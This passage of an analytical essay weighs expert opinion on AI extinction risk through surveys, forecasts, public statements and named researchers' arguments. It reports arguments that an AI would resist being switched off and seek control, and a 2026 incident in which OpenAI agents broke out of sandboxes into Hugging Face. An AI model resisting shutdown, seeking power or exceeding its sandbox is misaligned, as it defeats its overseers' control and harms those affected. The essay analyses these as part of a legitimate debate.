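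Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This assumes that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned. But concern could also lead people to learn, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject or make a career of it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. Even a few such people could produce a weak correlation between familiarity and concern across the whole sample.

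An experiment within the survey helps test the first explanation. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly chosen short passage, and rated the statements again. Three of the four passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data showed no clear effect of any passage.

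A single short reading does not seem to make many sceptics worried. The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. We can also infer little from it about the effect of months of study. A better test would be to assign sceptical researchers at random to a full course on AI safety and survey their views again a year later.

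The vocabulary questions may also underestimate what researchers know, because a researcher can understand an argument without knowing its name. About 51% of respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence".

### Whether better forecasters are less worried

Knowing about AI is also different from being good at forecasting, and the 2022 tournament compared people chosen for each. Its organisers, Karger and colleagues, rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. After months of discussion, the AI specialists' median estimate for extinction was 3%, still about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

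Superforecasters have predicted AI progress less accurately than specialists, so their general record is a weaker reason to prefer their lower figure. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. The tournament's organisers later scored forecasts for this and three other tests of AI ability, and found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. Both groups had expected much slower progress. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, neither group was clearly more accurate.

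The specialists predicted test scores better, but they could still be wrong about extinction, which also depends on politics and conflict. Nobody can yet measure how accurate the extinction forecasts are.

The speed of progress still matters to the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' forecasts implied that a deadly AI catastrophe was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because faster progress leaves less time to adapt. If the same multiplier applied to the superforecasters' 0.38%, their estimate would rise to about 2%, much closer to the specialists' 3%. But the specialists also underestimated progress, so they would have reason to raise their figure too, and some of the gap would remain.

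### What counts as a catastrophe

In surveys, "catastrophic" often refers to outcomes far less severe than extinction. One example is a late-2025 study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. Assuming that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

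These numbers include disasters far smaller than extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with a 5% chance of extinction with no time limit, although they look far more alarming. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage, and a million deaths would be about one in 8,000 of the people now alive. With a threshold this low, even false or misleading information had a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added together, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

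Raising the threshold lowers the estimates sharply. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though different participants and questions may explain some of the gap. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a survey on AI and national security that set its threshold at 10 million deaths. In that survey, 40% of respondents gave such a catastrophe at least a 5% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is the death of 10% of humanity, which would still leave more than seven billion people alive.

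An expert could therefore expect an AI catastrophe, as the Delphi study defines it, within five years and still consider human extinction almost impossible. The study is evidence that many experts fear serious harm from AI soon, but it cannot support the middle reading, which depends on estimates of how likely extinction or severe disempowerment is.

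## Public warnings and prominent dissent

Most people learn of expert concern about AI from public warnings rather than surveys. The best known warning is a one-sentence statement released by the Center for AI Safety on May 30, 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton, Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and authors of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Meta's leaders did not sign. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

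### What a signature shows

Because the statement gives no probability, people with very different estimates can sign it. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed it, and in August 2026 she described the odds of AI wiping out humanity as "not zero" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also signed, and in 2023 he gave a p(doom) above 80%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both estimates are consistent with signing, since even a 1% chance of losing everyone could justify a global effort.

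Hundreds of researchers signed the statement, but more than 20,000 people published at six leading AI venues in 2022 alone. If 500 of those people had signed, they would be about 2.5% of the group. The rest might disagree with the statement, dislike open letters or never have heard of this one. The statement is therefore good evidence for the weak reading, but almost no evidence about the typical researcher.

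### Why Hinton, Bengio and Russell are worried

Hinton used to think that general AI was decades away, but shortened his estimate around the time he left Google in 2023. One of his reasons is that digital systems can share knowledge far faster than people can. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then pool their knowledge by exchanging the numbers that store it, while people have to explain things in words. Hinton also argues that gaining more control would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, and that there are few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones.

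Bengio stresses how little anyone knows. In 2023 he said he had been asking colleagues for arguments that would convince him not to worry, and had not heard one. At the time, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. He has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to develop safer kinds of AI, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic about a technical solution. But he does not think a technical solution would be enough, because someone could misuse even a safe method for political ends, and competition pushes companies to keep building more powerful systems.

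Russell's main concern is control. He has long argued that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a machine that single-mindedly pursues a fixed objective will eventually act against them. He also argues that it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve its objective while off. In 2025 he compared the contest to build human-level AI to "a race towards the edge of a cliff", partly on the grounds that the chief executives in the race see a significant chance of extinction. That part of his remark adds no new evidence if those executives' opinions have already been counted.

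### Hinton's two figures

Hinton said in 2024 that he personally put the existential threat at more than 50%. In public he usually gives 10% to 20%, to allow for colleagues who disagree. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, quotes him saying he would use 10% if he were advising governments.

Deferring to colleagues in this way is reasonable, but it distorts any later average of the experts' figures. Suppose four researchers, each judging alone, would answer 50%, 10%, 2% and 2%, which average 16%. If the first researcher learns what the others think and publishes 16% instead of 50%, the published figures average 7.5%, less than half the average of their independent judgments. The three lower opinions have counted twice, once directly and once through their effect on the first researcher.

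Hinton's own figure is therefore the right one to use when collecting independent judgements. His public figure is closer to a summary of opinion among the people he knows, who are not a random sample of researchers. On the BBC in September 2026, he called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That is at the bottom of his usual range, but the remark alone does not show whether his own view has changed.

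### Where LeCun disagrees

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He disagrees with the other two about how capable today's methods are, what intelligent machines would want, and how hard they would be to control.

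In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that Hinton considers large language models more intelligent than LeCun himself does, and is more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI. The models have improved enormously since then. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This makes it harder to dismiss language models as a dead end, though excelling at mathematics does not prove that they can match people at everything.

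LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, noting that the cleverest people are often not the ones who seek power. The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers used to make the related argument that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now places his old objections among those that first come to mind and already have well-known answers, although he remains very uncertain about the risk. The usual answer to this one is that a system can be dangerous without human desires, just as a chess program will take its opponent's queen without hatred if that helps it win.

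To keep AI under control, LeCun proposes building it so that it has to satisfy certain objectives and cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks designing the guardrails is manageable because it resembles writing laws for people. But laws have loopholes, and they work partly because police and courts can usually match the people they restrain. More immediately, today's leading models do not work the way LeCun proposes, so even if his design is safe, that is no reason to think they are.

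People disagree in the same way about a hack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may well be right about the cause, but the worried experts' concern does not depend on the agents being malicious. They fear systems that pursue an assigned task in ways nobody intended, and a company whose poor security fails to contain today's agents could also fail to contain more dangerous ones.

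### Where Ng disagrees

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the education company Coursera, objects mainly that the danger is remote and vague. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When the 2023 statement appeared, he replied that AI would help humanity survive real threats such as pandemics and asteroids, so people who care about survival should want it to develop faster. Later that year he described trying and failing to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to start a simulated nuclear war.

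Ng has also argued that people already manage things far more powerful than any individual, such as corporations and governments. He adds that imperfect control can improve with experience, as when engineers learned from early aeroplane crashes.

Russell replies to the Mars comparison that humanity is behaving as if it were moving everyone to Mars without planning what they would breathe. The aeroplane comparison fails if people cannot recover from the first serious accident, but Ng doubts that it would be so severe. As for the test of GPT-4, almost nobody claims that present models could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is among the most worried lab employees, said in September 2026 that "the risk from present models is low", according to Manx Radio.

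### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Many worried experts expect an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that nobody has shown that AI can sustain one. Existing systems can improve their own code or the algorithms that train them, but in his view they do so within frameworks that people designed. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but, after seventy years, still cannot make them sustain one another.

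This is a good reason not to treat an intelligence explosion as inevitable, but a weaker reason to consider one improbable. Researchers are making rapid progress on automating parts of AI research, and a process can work before anyone has demonstrated it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan do not assume that AI will reach superintelligence either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they nonetheless describe AI as transformative, expect rapid progress to continue, and take the automation of AI research seriously. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their view, the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to AI's harms, among other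 measures.

Their position shows why it is misleading to sort experts into those who fear extinction and those who think AI is harmless. Its weak point on extinction is its reliance on slow organisational change. Hospitals and banks may take decades to adopt a new system, but an AI developer can use one internally on the day it finishes training, and an agent that escapes can act without anyone adopting it.

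### The warnings of 2026

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* came from inside the industry. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, although Meta's leaders had not been on the 2023 list. The signatories warned that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They did not mention extinction or give a probability, so the statement does not show how many of them expect extinction.

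On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after more than two years at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure they are under, but did not call it fake.

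Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and gave a figure of his own. In October Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, published a much higher one. Such numbers measure different things, though news coverage often lists them together. The table adds some earlier estimates, including a 2025 one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeated.

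| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No end date, but actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide the outcome |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
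| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |

Hubinger and Irving may disagree less than they appear to, because someone could consistently give extinction a 15% chance within ten years and a 50% chance eventually. Estimates also depend heavily on which outcomes they include. At least 26 of the 46 percentage points in the estimate by Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, come from futures in which most people do not die. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

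In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says that his 50% estimate is not precise and reflects fundamental disagreements that may remain unresolved until it is too late. But uncertainty alone does not lead to 50%. If extinction requires three independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 12.5%. If survival instead requires three such things to go right, the probability of extinction is 87.5%. Much of the dispute between worried and sceptical experts is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

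### What silent colleagues think

Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in public. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they tend to be. If Coxon and Marks are right, public statements understate concern inside the labs. But both were giving their impressions of colleagues, and people usually know best the colleagues who share their interests. Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

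The supportive replies to Coxon do not settle the matter either. If thirty people at a company of several thousand publicly agree with a warning, the rest could mostly agree, mostly disagree or have no settled opinion. Sceptics may not want to dispute a colleague's warning in front of millions of people, and worried employees may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of those who spoke up, said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction. An anonymous survey of everyone at the frontier labs would be much better evidence of what employees think than more public posts.

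Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that public anger about data centres had made people receptive, and that they may also have been copying one another's alarm. Alarm copied in this way can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for the warning either.

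In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies commonly think. He considers other parts of the warning speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

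Critics read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, since it appeared weeks before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. LeCun made a similar charge in May 2026, when chief executives were predicting mass job losses. He said they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune, 2026). He has also accused companies such as Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would hurt openly available models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). Yet in October LeCun called talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right about that, profit is a weaker explanation for the warnings, though companies can misjudge their own interests.

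The marketing theory is hard to apply to Coxon. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up money and could no longer gain from a higher valuation there. He still owns OpenAI shares, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness is unlikely to raise their price. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

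If companies issue warnings to get regulation that burdens smaller rivals, they should welcome demanding rules. But the New York legislator Alex Bores, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This counts against the simplest form of the theory that companies want favourable regulation, because large companies can bear the expense of audits more easily than small ones. It also gives people reason to distrust OpenAI's corporate statements. A company might still favour rules it helped to write, or an international slowdown that preserved its lead.

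The conflict of interest is therefore a stronger objection to statements by companies and their chief executives than to warnings by individual employees, and it barely applies to Hinton, who no longer works for Google.

### Whether the dissenters have interests too

Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building world models for industry. World models learn to predict how their surroundings behave, and LeCun promotes them as an alternative to relying on language models. If he persuades people that language models cannot reach human-level AI, his company looks like a better investment. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and strict regulation could make that business harder. Worried experts outside the big companies have interests too, since Bengio's LawZero and Irving's research nonprofit, Resolution,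 depend on people believing that AI safety needs more work.

LeCun held much the same opinions long before he founded AMI Labs, although he then worked for Meta, which also had a stake in the debate. LeCun's and Amodei's interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but do not show that either is mistaken.

Some dissent has no obvious commercial motive. Three of the five experts in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) answered no. Four of the five declared no relevant interests beyond their academic posts, and the fifth had previously worked on a project with OpenAI funding, so at least two of the three who said no had declared no such interests. Five people are far too few to show how common their opinions are.
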